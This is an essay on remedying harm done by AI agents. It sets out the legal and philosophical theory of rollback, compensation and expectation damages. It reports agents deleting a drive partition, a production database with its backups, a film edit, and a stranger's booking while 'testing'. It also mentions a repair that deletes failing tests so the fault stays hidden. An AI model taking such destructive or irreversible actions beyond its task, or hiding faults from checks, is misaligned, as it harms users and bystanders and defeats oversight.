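In the 42 incidents categorized as "no effective repair", the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or get a meaningful remedy. In 22 of these, the agent had little autonomy, and the problem was usually something it had said. For instance, Microsoft's Copilot falsely said that a German journalist had committed the crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted three days. The other 20 involved agents with more autonomy and problems caused by their actions.

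Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing one project's cache of temporary files when it ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Wang and colleagues describe this as a destroyed recovery path, because the command removed what was needed to undo it.

Another agent removed a gym member from a waiting list while testing what it could do in the gym's booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. The member had no connection with the agent or its user, and no obvious way to ask either for a remedy.

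These figures describe publicly reported failures. People rarely report a deleted folder that they restored from a backup, so the study can't show how often agents' mistakes are beyond repair.

### The PocketOS deletion

It can also be hard to tell whether data is really gone. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of them cannot operate without it. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had a problem with its login details while working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. About nine seconds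 later, the live database and every volume-level backup were gone. Crane reported losing three months of reservations.

The day after Crane described the deletion online, Railway's chief executive contacted him and had the data back within 30 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) called the recovery apparently complete. The deletion had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site.

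The agent had left itself and Crane unable to recover the data, but Railway still could. If the agent had told Crane that the data was gone for good, it would have been wrong, and he might have stopped looking for a way to recover it. An agent in this position should report that it cannot recover the data itself and ask whoever hosts the data whether they can.

The incident also shows that whether an action is reversible can change. The agent had used Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the company instructions, and deletions there took effect immediately. Deletions from the dashboard, which people use, were already delayed by 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for the API. The same command can now be undone for two days but may be irreversible after that, so an agent needs to know how long it has to undo an action.

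Other deletions have ended less well. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season. If no copy of an edit survives, someone has to make it again, which is closer to fulfilment than to restoration.

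### Problems with a successful rollback

Even a rollback that works as intended can erase records worth keeping. Suppose an engineer restores Mara's shop records to exactly how they were before the overwriting. She gets back the $400 in orders that had arrived by then, but loses the $800 in orders that customers placed afterwards. By the strict definition, this is a perfect restoration. The engineer would do better to copy the later orders out first and then add them to the restored records, which would bring her close to the no-harm position.

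When courts undo a transaction, they also make allowances for what people have done since. The singer Gilbert O'Sullivan signed contracts under the undue influence of his manager when he was young and unknown. The English Court of Appeal set the contracts aside in *O'Sullivan v Management Agency and Music Ltd* (1985). It made the management companies give up their profits but let them keep reasonable pay for their work, because they had contributed to his success.

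A rollback also does not undo effects outside the system. Loading Sunday's backup does not recall emails the shop has sent or parcels it has shipped. It can even add confusion, because a customer with a receipt for Tuesday's order may write to a shop that no longer has a record of it. Before rolling anything back, an agent should list what has already reached other people and deal with each item separately.

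Those people may have relied on the new state. By the time anyone tries to restore the gym member's place, the next person on the list may have got a spot in the class and hired a babysitter. Putting the first member back would take something from someone who did nothing wrong.

The law often protects people like this. In *Phillips v Brooks* (1919), a man posing as someone wealthy bought a ring from a jeweller with a worthless cheque, then pawned the ring. The jeweller could have cancelled the sale while the man still had the ring, but the pawnbroker had lent money on it in good faith and was entitled to it. A similar defence protects a person who receives money by mistake. Since *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), English law has reduced what she must return if she has changed her position in good faith because of the payment, for instance by giving some of it to charity.

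In *Mnemosyne*, Chang and Geng (2026) build a comparable protection into software. A language model can propose a repair, but a separate program with fixed rules determines whether it takes effect. One rule blocks a compensating action if later work that is still in effect depends on the step it would reverse. For example, the program would not let an agent reverse a reservation and issue a refund while shipped goods still depended on that reservation.

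This rule is stricter than the law's defence, which usually reduces what someone must give back rather than cancelling the claim. It also does nothing for the gym member, who is as innocent as the person who took her place. It might be fairest for the gym to add a place to the class and the deployer to pay for it.

A rollback can also destroy evidence. Mara's damaged files may hold the only trace of which orders came in after the overwriting. If the agent restores the backup over them, she may be unable to prove that she lost $1,200, and the deployer may never find the bug. The risk is greater when the agent that made the mistake also repairs the damage, because the repair can hide the mistake even if nobody intended it to. Chang and Geng give the example of a repair that deletes a program's failing tests but leaves the fault in place.

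Chang and Geng's system keeps a permanent log and rejects any repair that would delete or obscure the evidence that prompted it, unless the program can confirm that the problem is gone. In nine benchmarks, it rejected every targeted violation and still accepted valid work. In a small trial, it accepted 24 of the 40 changes that four language models proposed partway through a job. However, its guarantee covers only hazards that someone has written into the rules. For Mara, copying the damaged files to a safe place before loading the backup would provide most of the same benefit.

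Restoring the earlier state also doesn't compensate for losses in the meantime. PocketOS recovered its data, but only after some 30 hours of disruption. The English case *Whittington v Seale-Hayne* (1900) shows how much restoration can leave out. Poultry breeders leased a farm after the landlord's side wrongly but innocently assured them it was sanitary. The water was contaminated, the manager fell ill, and most of the birds died or became worthless. The court unwound the lease and gave the breeders back their rent, rates and the cost of repairs the lease required, but awarded nothing for the birds, the lost profits or the medical bills. Legislation has since made damages available in many cases of this kind.

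Mara faces a smaller version of the same problem. Rebuilding her old system on Wednesday does not give her back the hours she has spent dealing with the fault, and if it delays the new system, it will not save Friday's sale either.

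## Compensating the loss

Money can reach losses that a rollback leaves behind, such as the hours Mara spent dealing with the fault. Whichever position one aims at, the money or other substitute should leave her as well off as she would be there. If U is again her utility, the right sum, c, is the one that satisfies

U(what she has now, plus c) = U(the chosen position)

For lost profit, c can be calculated by subtraction, but for a lost family photograph it may not exist. Courts often award less than c even when it is easy to calculate, because several legal rules exclude part of the loss.

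### Kinds of loss

Direct loss is the damage itself, measured by the value of what the person lost or the cost of repairing the damage. Mara's direct loss includes the $300 for re-entering her orders and any fee she paid for the failed move. Consequential loss is the further loss that the damage causes, such as the $4,000 she would have made from the sale.

The labels matter because suppliers' contracts often exclude liability for "consequential loss". English courts have tended to read those words narrowly, as covering only losses that come from a customer's special circumstances, so Mara may still be able to claim ordinary lost profits there. American courts more often count lost profits as consequential. The same clause in the deployer's terms could therefore leave her with a claim for $4,000 in England and none in the United States.

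Courts rarely award anything for distress when someone breaks a contract, unless the contract was for pleasure or peace of mind. In the English case *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1973), a solicitor paid about £63 for a skiing holiday that the brochure described as a house party, and he spent the second week as the only guest. The Court of Appeal awarded him £125, roughly twice the price, because he had paid for enjoyment. A couple whose agent ruins their honeymoon booking might have a similar claim. Mara bought a business service, so she would probably get nothing for her sleepless nights.

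### Four limits on what courts award

**Causation.** The harmed person must show that the wrong caused the loss. Mara can easily show this for the $1,200, since the agent overwrote the records the shop needed to fill those orders. For the $4,000, she must show that a competent move would have been finished by Friday and that she would have held the sale. If a later event, such as a breakdown of the payment service, would have ruined the sale anyway, this part of her claim fails.

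The leading case on foreseeability is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill's crankshaft broke, and the owners gave it to a carrier to take to an engineer, who would use it as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late, so the mill stood idle for longer. The court refused to make the carrier pay the lost profits. It held that a party who breaks a contract must pay for losses that arise naturally from the breach, and for losses that both parties could reasonably have had in mind as its probable result when they made the contract. The lost profits fit neither description, because many millers would have had a spare shaft and the owners had not told the carrier that they had none.

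Mara's $1,200 loss arises naturally, because a shop that loses its order records will usually lose orders. Her claim to the $4,000 is less certain, because the test depends on what the parties knew when they made the contract. She told the agent about the sale on Monday, but she may have subscribed in January. A court would have to decide whether Monday's request created a new contract and whether telling the agent counts as telling the deployer. Mara could reply that any company serving online shops knows that they hold sales.

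That reply works better for an ordinary sale than for an exceptional one. In *Victoria Laundry v Newman Industries* (1949), a laundry received a boiler about five months late. The Court of Appeal let it claim the ordinary profits of a growing laundry, but not the unusually high profits from government dyeing contracts that the seller knew nothing about. If $3,000 of Mara's $4,000 would have come from a single hotel chain, she might recover only the remaining $1,000.

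**Reasonable certainty.** American courts in particular require evidence that establishes the amount of a loss with reasonable certainty. Payment receipts can prove Mara's $1,200 almost to the cent. The $4,000 is a forecast, and she would need something like last year's sales figures to support it. New businesses have often failed to meet this standard. In *Evergreen Amusement Corp v Milstead* (1955), a contractor finished work on a drive-in cinema late, and Maryland's highest court refused to award lost profits for the missed weeks because the cinema had no earlier seasons to compare them with.

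The agent may have destroyed the figures that Mara needs to prove her loss. Courts sometimes resolve the resulting doubt against the wrongdoer. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. A deployer whose agent erased the sales history should probably accept Mara's honest estimate on the same principle.

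**The duty to limit the loss.** Lawyers call this mitigation. The harmed person cannot claim for losses she could have avoided by taking reasonable steps, though she can claim what those steps cost her. Mara can save $1,200 in orders by spending $300, so she can claim only $300 for those orders. Suppose she could also move the sale to the following week and still make $3,000. She could then claim the other $1,000 from the sale, for a total of $1,300, a quarter of the $5,200 she stood to lose.

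Mara may even have to accept help from the party that harmed her. In *Payzu v Saunders* (1919), a seller of silk wrongly refused to keep supplying a buyer on credit but offered to supply him for cash. The buyer refused, prices rose, and the court would not let him claim the increase. If the deployer offers to have a person re-enter Mara's orders for free, she should probably agree. She could much more easily justify refusing an offer to let the same agent try again without supervision.

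A careful claimant can still recover the loss the wrong caused her under the rules on causation and mitigation. But the rules on foreseeability and certainty can leave a real loss uncompensated, so a deployer that pays only what a court would order may not have made its user whole.

### Whether money can make someone whole

The equation at the start of this section follows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A payment fully compensates someone for an act if she is no worse off with both the act and the payment than she would have been with neither. The smallest such payment leaves her indifferent between the two outcomes.

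Suppose an agent pays a $350 fare when the same seat was on sale for $200. Once the user gets $150 back, perhaps with a little extra for her trouble, she has nothing left to complain about.

Now suppose the agent deletes ten years of a user's family photographs. Some sum might fully compensate her, but nobody else can observe it, and she has a reason to exaggerate if the deployer asks her. Market prices don't help, because strangers would pay almost nothing for her pictures. Owners tend to value even ordinary objects more than buyers do. In a 1990 experiment, the economists Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of the participants, who typically wanted about twice as much for a mug as the others would pay.

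A leaked secret raises a different problem, because the indifference test makes the payment depend on how much the user minds. If an agent emails a user's medical diagnosis to her colleagues, she would get less if she is stoical than if she is anxious, which seems unfair when the leak is the same.

Nozick also saw that compensation paid afterwards can be less than the person could have negotiated beforehand. Someone who asks permission may have to offer a share of what he stands to gain, whereas someone who acts first and pays later only has to restore the other person to her earlier position. An agent that overwrites a user's files without asking takes away her chance to refuse or to set a price.

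In *Theories of Compensation* (1989), the political philosopher Robert Goodin drew a distinction that is easier for an agent to apply. Some compensation gives people other means to the same ends, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg. Other compensation gives them different satisfactions, such as a paid cruise for someone who is bereaved. Goodin argued that the cruise is inferior even if it makes the person just as happy overall, because it leaves her with a different life from the one she had chosen. He concluded that where only this inferior kind is available, society should try harder to prevent the harm rather than let people cause it and pay.

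Paying the user $150 for the fare replaces exactly the means she lost, because she can spend it on whatever she had planned. The agent can look for partial replacements for the photographs before anyone offers a voucher. Relatives may have copies, old messages may contain smaller versions, and a specialist may be able to recover the drive. The agent can ask the colleagues to delete the email, but it cannot make them forget the diagnosis. Goodin's conclusion suggests that an agent should ask before it sends anything confidential, even if it can act without asking when the worst outcome is a $150 overpayment.

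In *Property and Personhood* (1982), the legal scholar Margaret Radin compared a wedding ring stolen from a jeweller with one stolen from a loving wearer. Insurance can reimburse the jeweller, but perhaps no amount of money can put the wearer back where she was. Her later article *Compensation and Commensurability* (1993) challenges the idea that harm and money can be measured on a single scale. On this view, no amount of money would make up for the user's deleted photographs.

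Radin still saw a place for paying such people, because a payment can be a way to acknowledge a wrong without treating the money as equal to the loss. This seems right, but it doesn't tell a deployer how much to pay. English judges face the same difficulty with injuries. They rely on published ranges, which keep awards similar for similar injuries and don't require anyone to believe that the figure for a lost eye is what an eye is worth.

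### Fixed sums and measured losses

A tariff sets the payment by the type of event, without measuring what the particular person lost. Tau-bench, a benchmark that tests AI agents in simulated customer-service conversations, includes one in the policy for its imaginary airline. The agent can issue certificates, which work as credit for later bookings:

- For a cancelled flight, the amount is $100 per passenger.
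- For a delayed flight, it is $50 per passenger, but only if the customer wants to change or cancel the reservation and the agent has already done so.

To receive a certificate, the customer must have silver or gold membership, travel insurance or a business-class seat. The agent must confirm the facts first, and it may not offer a certificate unless the customer complains and explicitly asks for compensation.

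These payments depend little on what the customer lost. A family of four with gold membership gets $400 for a cancelled flight even if the next one leaves an hour later, while an uninsured economy passenger who misses a wedding and loses a $900 hotel booking gets nothing. The certificate is a gesture, to use the policy's own word. The policy also sets no payment for the agent's own mistakes, such as booking the wrong city.

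The benchmark rewards agents for following the policy. It compares the airline's database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state, so an agent that sent the stranded wedding guest $900 would fail. This is a reasonable test of obedience, but a high score does not show that an agent can work out what it owes someone.

Even compensation rules this short are easy to misapply. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* uses only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because the others had problems, including answer keys in which ineligible customers received certificates.

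With a tariff, the user needs no evidence and gets paid quickly, and a persuasive or dishonest user cannot talk the agent into paying more. Governments use tariffs for the same reasons. An EU regulation of 2004 fixed compensation for many cancelled flights at €250, €400 or €600, depending mainly on the distance. A deployer could combine the two methods by having its agent pay a modest fixed sum at once and a person assess any larger loss. The fixed payment should count toward the final amount, and accepting it should not require the user to give up the rest of her claim.

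### Refunds when an agent buys the wrong thing

The easiest refund often comes from the seller. In the EU and the UK, consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery and get the price back. They need no reason, so they can cancel even if the mistake was their agent's. However, the right does not cover goods made to order, most travel tickets, or hotel rooms for particular dates, and travel is one of the main things people ask agents to book. Mara could not use it for her shop either, because it protects only consumers.

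American law gives online shoppers no general right to cancel a purchase because they changed their minds, so they depend on the seller's policy. Flights are a partial exception. For bookings made directly with an airline at least a week before departure, US rules have long required the airline either to hold the fare for 24 hours or to allow free cancellation within that time. An agent that books a flight should therefore check the date and destination again immediately after paying, while a mistaken booking may still be free to cancel.

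Banks and card issuers refund unauthorized payments, but a mistaken purchase by the user's own agent is unlikely to count as one. US law limits a credit card holder's liability to $50 if someone uses the card without authority, but a user who gives her agent the card and asks it to shop has given it some authority. She can dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, but this does not help if the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

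The position is similar for bank accounts and debit cards, which fall under the federal Regulation E. A transfer generally does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The customer gave the agent access if it counts as another person, and made the transfer herself if it is merely a tool, so either way the transfer would generally not count as unauthorized. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes the effect as turning a shared password into a transfer of liability.

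JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The bank also began blocking outside agents from its accounts, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on November 24, make customers responsible for what their agents do in their accounts, including mistakes, according to Colliander's *Bankerna* (2026).

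A bank's terms cannot remove rights that federal law gives consumers, so these warnings do not settle the matter. Nobody yet knows how far those rights extend to agents. Financial services lawyers expect the question to test existing consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Fully autonomous shopping agents are not yet widely available in the UK. The consumer organization Which? attributes this largely to payment rules that require "active consent" at the point of sale. A user who approves a purchase with the wrong date at that point will find it harder to argue that she did not authorize the payment.

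Google has developed a payment protocol that keeps a detailed record of what an agent spends, but Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, points out that the protocol does not help a user whose agent buys something she didn't approve. The record could show that the agent exceeded its instructions, but someone must still have a duty to compensate her.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent that is supposed to exchange a user's $10,000 for Canadian dollars but loses it all on an unauthorized bet. His statement that nobody currently has to pay the user back is too sweeping, because she may have a claim against the deployer for breach of contract or negligence. But it fairly describes her practical position if the deployer's terms exclude such losses and the bank treats the bet as hers.

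### Destroyed data under the EU's new liability rules

European law will soon give some users a stronger claim when software destroys their data. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) requires EU countries to hold manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software and AI systems, even if the manufacturers were not careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

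Individuals can claim for the destruction or corruption of data, including the cost of recovering or restoring it. A user whose agent wipes her private drive could claim what a data-recovery firm charges her. She may have no financial loss to claim if she has a backup, can download the files again for free, or gets them back from the company. The company therefore has a good reason to try restoring the files first.

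The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) explains that courts may presume a defect when damage results from an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use. An agent that deletes a whole drive while clearing temporary files seems likely to qualify. Manufacturers cannot use their terms of service to exclude or cap this liability, though a court can reduce the award if the user's negligence contributed to the damage.

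The Directive does not cover data used for professional purposes, even if the person also uses it privately, so Mara could claim nothing for her order records. A family photograph that she had put on the shop's website would probably be excluded too. The rule for physical property is less strict. If a defective product destroys a laptop that Mara uses for both work and home, she can claim for the laptop, but not for the files she used in her business.

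Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not create liability under the Directive by themselves, although other laws may cover them. Of the three examples above, the Directive therefore covers the photographs but not the overpaid fare or the leaked diagnosis. Manufacturers must pay for all material losses, but for non-material losses, such as distress, only as far as national law allows. German law generally allows such payments only for injuries to interests like health or freedom, so a German family would probably recover the cost of trying to rescue its photographs but nothing for the photographs themselves.

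EU countries must write the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. In August, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken initial steps (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. As of December 4, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

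Delay matters because one private party normally cannot sue another under a directive until their country has adopted it into national law. An Austrian user who loses her photographs in January may have to rely on the older national rules, or try to claim against the state for missing the deadline.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. Agents already on sale by then remain under the 1985 rules, which do not list data as a separate kind of damage. A substantial modification, but not a routine update, can make an existing product count as a new one. If a deployer replaces the model behind its agent in January 2027, a court may have to decide whether that change was substantial.

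## Delivering the outcome the user asked for

If the agent finishes Mara's move by Friday, she will have a working new system, which she did not have on Monday. Restoring her records would only give back what was already hers. Delivering what she asked for therefore seems to need a further justification. Contract lawyers have argued about that justification since 1936, when the Duke law professor Lon Fuller and his student William Perdue asked why courts award people the value of what they were promised.

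### Three interests

*The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (Fuller and Perdue, 1936) distinguishes three interests that a court might protect when someone breaks a promise to another person, the promisee.

- The restitution interest is the promisee's interest in getting back what she handed over.
- The reliance interest is her interest in not being worse off for having trusted the promise. It covers money she spent and can also cover other offers she turned down.
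- The expectation interest is her interest in getting what was promised, either through an order to perform or through its value in money.

The American Law Institute adopted this scheme in section 344 of its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which Open Casebook's *Remedies* reprints with the Institute's examples. In one, a builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000, and the work will cost him $90,000. The owner backs out after the builder has spent $60,000, none of which he can salvage. The owner has paid nothing, and the unfinished building is worth $40,000 to him.

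| Interest | How to calculate it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The $100,000 price, less the $30,000 the builder no longer has to spend | $70,000 |
| Reliance | What the builder has spent | $60,000 |
| Restitution | What the owner has gained | $40,000 |

The expectation interest is $10,000 more than the reliance interest because it includes the builder's profit. If the owner had backed out before the builder did anything, the expectation interest would have been $10,000 and the other two would have been zero.

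The expectation interest is not always the largest. If the job were going to cost the builder $110,000, he would still have needed to spend $50,000 when the owner backed out, so his expectation interest would be only $50,000. Courts generally don't let him claim the full $60,000 he spent, because that would rescue him from a bad bargain. Similarly, if Mara's sale was going to lose money, finishing the move on time would not have made her richer.

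Fuller and Perdue described the reliance interest as putting the promisee back where he was before the promise. Section 344 instead describes it as putting him where he would have been if there had been no contract. Only that hypothetical position can include the contractor Mara might have hired. Since Fuller and Perdue also wanted to count lost opportunities, section 344 fits their argument better than their own wording does.

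### Something the promisee never had

Judges usually present expectation damages as ordinary compensation. Fuller and Perdue thought this was a mistake, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Compensation makes good a loss, and a person can only lose something she had.
2. Someone who has received a promise does not yet have the promised thing.
3. Expectation damages give her the value of that thing.
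4. They therefore give her "something he never had", and are not compensation in the usual sense.

Fuller and Perdue argue that saying the broken promise deprived her of what she expected merely restates the rule, because the missing performance looks like a loss only to someone who already believes she should have received it.

Fuller and Perdue concluded that, of the three interests, restitution has the strongest claim to relief, reliance a weaker one and expectation the weakest. In a restitution case, A takes one unit from B and keeps it, so the gap between them grows by two. In a reliance case, A causes B to lose one unit without gaining anything, so the gap grows by one. In an expectation case, A only fails to hand over a unit he promised, so B has what she had before. In Aristotle's terms, they said, a court that protects expectations moves from corrective justice, which repairs a disturbed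 situation, to distributive justice, which creates a new one.

On this ranking, the deployer should first return any fee it kept for the failed move, then compensate Mara for the orders she lost by trusting the agent, and last for the profit she would have made from the sale. This order seems reasonable for a deployer that cannot do everything, but it is nearly the reverse of Mara's priorities, because she stands to lose far more from missing the sale than from an unreturned fee.

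### Why courts protect expectations anyway

Fuller and Perdue did not want courts to stop protecting expectations, but they looked for a better reason to do it. They rejected the argument that people resent broken promises, because courts refuse to enforce many promises whose breach causes plenty of resentment. They also rejected the argument that the parties have made a kind of private law, which the court merely applies. Most contracts don't specify what should happen if someone breaks them, so a court could respect the parties' wishes and still award only reliance losses.

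They found an economic explanation more plausible. Where people buy and sell on credit, a promise of future goods is already worth something, so breaking it makes the promisee poorer. But a promise is valuable partly because courts enforce it, so its value cannot fully explain why they do.

They relied most on a practical reason. Doctors often charge the full fee for a missed appointment. The doctor could have seen another patient in that time, but she would struggle to prove who. The full fee is a good estimate of what she gave up, even though charging it looks like a claim to the promised fee. People who enter a contract usually pass up other opportunities too, and expectation damages compensate them without making them prove it.

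Fuller and Perdue added that a remedy that is easy to apply discourages people from breaking contracts, and that people act on agreements more readily if they don't have to keep evidence of everything they gave up. They compared the rule to a fine for running a red light when no other car is in sight.

These reasons apply well to Mara. Her reliance interest is $4,700 if she would have hired the contractor and $1,200 if she would have kept the old system, and nobody can be sure which. Most people who give a task to an agent have even less evidence, because they don't collect quotes before asking someone to book a train. Probably the best practical argument for fulfilment is that if the agent delivers what the user asked for on time, nobody has to work out what the user would have done instead.

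The reasons are weaker outside business. Fuller and Perdue discuss an uncle who promises his nephew $1,000 to buy a car. The nephew then buys one for $500. Samuel Williston, who was drafting the first *Restatement* of contract law, thought the uncle could owe the full $1,000. But the nephew gave up no other bargain, and the amount he spent in reliance on the promise is easy to measure, so it is hard to see why he should get more than $500.

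Klass, in *Fuller & Perdue*, highlights the article's more general point that a court's reason for granting a remedy can differ from the way it measures that remedy. A court may award the promised profit to protect reliance because it has no better way to measure reliance. The size of an award therefore does not show what the court was trying to protect.

### Replies from Benson and Craswell

The legal philosopher Peter Benson rejects the second premise of the argument. In *Contract as a transfer of ownership*, compensation has three steps: the claimant has a protected interest, the defendant does something incompatible with it, and the court puts the claimant where she would have been if the defendant had respected it. Expectation damages fit this pattern if the promisee acquires something when the parties make the contract.

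Benson argues that someone who agrees to buy a horse immediately gets a right to it against the seller, although not yet against the rest of the world. On his view, a seller who then refuses to deliver interferes with something the buyer already has, and a court gives it back to her by awarding damages or ordering delivery.

Benson (2019), in *Unity and Multiplicity in Contract Law*, ties this right to consideration, the common-law requirement that each side give or promise something in return for what the other promises. A promise of a gift transfers nothing, so the nephew would have no right of this kind to his $1,000. A user of a free AI assistant may have given enough if she agreed to supply her data in exchange for the service, because the two sides of a bargain need not be equal in value.

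Benson's account explains why a court can enforce a business agreement the day after the parties sign it, before anyone has relied on it. Fuller and Perdue could still ask why signing should transfer a right. Benson can call expectation damages compensation without contradiction, but someone who doubted that Mara was entitled to a working system before the agent built it may also doubt that she acquired a right to one when the deployer accepted the job.

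In *Against Fuller and Perdue*, Craswell (2000) calls Fuller and Perdue's article a classic but argues that its three interests are no longer useful for analysis. He argues that modern theories of contract hardly depend on the three interests, and that the interests describe the cases badly because they hide similarities between remedies that supposedly protect different interests and differences between remedies that supposedly protect the same one.

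Mara's case illustrates the second problem. Finishing her move and paying her damages would both protect her expectation interest. But finishing on time would give her everything she stood to gain from the sale, while damages could be limited to a small fraction of it. So a designer who tells an agent to "protect the user's expectation interest" leaves most of the decision open.

Craswell's follow-up article, *How We Got This Way*, suggests that the scheme may have survived partly because it fits the naive view that every wrong takes away some piece of property and the remedy is to return it. Craswell does not find that view convincing. Benson's theory resembles it but is much more careful, so the two critics of Fuller and Perdue would probably disagree with each other at least as much as with Fuller and Perdue.

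### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known legal decision about false advice from a chatbot, and it shows how hard it can be to keep the measures apart. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and its website's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline did not accept applications after travel, as explained on another page of its website.

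Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the ordinary price, for CA$794.98 and CA$845.38, and applied in time. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one page of the site against another.

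Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, the tribunal said that Moffatt should be in the same position as if the false statement had not been made, which is a reliance measure. It then calculated the refund that the chatbot had described. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way, and the airline offered no evidence of a different figure. The tribunal added taxes and charges, subtracted the result from what Moffatt had paid, and awarded $650.88 plus interest and fees. Two $10 arithmetic errors made the award $20 too low, since the decision's own figures give a difference of $670.88.

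| Measure | What would have happened | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Air Canada gives the refund the chatbot described | $670.88 |
| Reliance, version 1 | The chatbot gives the right answer, and Moffatt gets the reduced fare before flying | $670.88 |
| Reliance, version 2 | The chatbot gives the right answer, and Moffatt stays at home | Between nothing and about $880 |

The last row matters because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. If Moffatt would have stayed home instead, the loss is the $1,640.36 spent on tickets minus the value of the trip. That value was less than the full fare, but presumably at least the roughly $760 Moffatt expected to pay in total. The tribunal didn't explore this. It subtracted the market value from the price paid, and treated the $380 fare as the market value. But the market value of a last-minute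 seat usually means what the airline charges other passengers for it, and by that measure Moffatt would have received nothing.

The award therefore matches what the chatbot led Moffatt to expect, even though the tribunal stated a different aim. This may be the gap that Klass describes, since the promised refund was much easier to calculate than what the trip was worth to a bereaved grandchild. The tribunal may also simply have been imprecise. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, and building a theory of remedies on it would be unwise.

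The chatbot had described a payment, so Air Canada could have delivered exactly what Moffatt expected by processing the form. Instead it offered a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill, which Moffatt did not accept, and later tried to deduct the $200 from anything it owed. When an agent wrongly tells a user that she can have a modest sum of money, the deployer will often spend less by honouring the statement than by arguing about which baseline applies.

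### What an agent has promised

When the user asked for a task instead of a payment, someone has to establish what position the user was promised. Suppose Mara typed, "Move my order records to the new system before Friday's sale," and the agent answered that everything would be ready by Thursday night. It is easy to confuse what she asked for, what the agent said it would do, what she could reasonably expect and what she hoped for.

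Her instruction alone does not bind the deployer, because asking for something does not commit anyone else to provide it. The *Restatement*, as given in Open Casebook's *Introduction*, defines a promise as a sign of someone's intention to act in a particular way that justifies the other person in understanding that a commitment has been made. "Everything will be ready by Thursday night" probably qualifies, whereas "I'll see what I can do" probably doesn't. An agent cannot be a party to a contract, so any commitment is the deployer's. After *Moffatt*, a deployer can't count on avoiding responsibility for what its software tells customers, so it has good reason to stop an agent from guaranteeing things the agent may not be able to deliver.

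Mara also expects things that neither of them mentioned, such as her existing orders surviving the move. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why so much goes unsaid. Nobody can write a complete contract, one that specifies what to do in every possible situation, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and some things are impossible to describe or check. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The paper argues that the objectives designers give AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons.

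Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. One day a vase is in its path. The reward does not account for vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk around it. She knows that courts and custom add implied terms to her contract, and that she may have to pay for the vase or lose her job if she breaks it. She also knows from the same background what the contract does not require, such as finishing the job if her employer locks her out.

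Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think designers can simply write these norms into a machine. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case the vase would not matter unless it was sacred to those patients. They suggest building systems that can consult outside norms as a person would. Current agents can do this to some extent because their language models learned from a great deal of human writing. An agent asked whether moving a shop's records includes keeping them would surely say yes. Mara's agent overwrote the records anyway, so knowing an implied term is not enough to make an agent comply with it.

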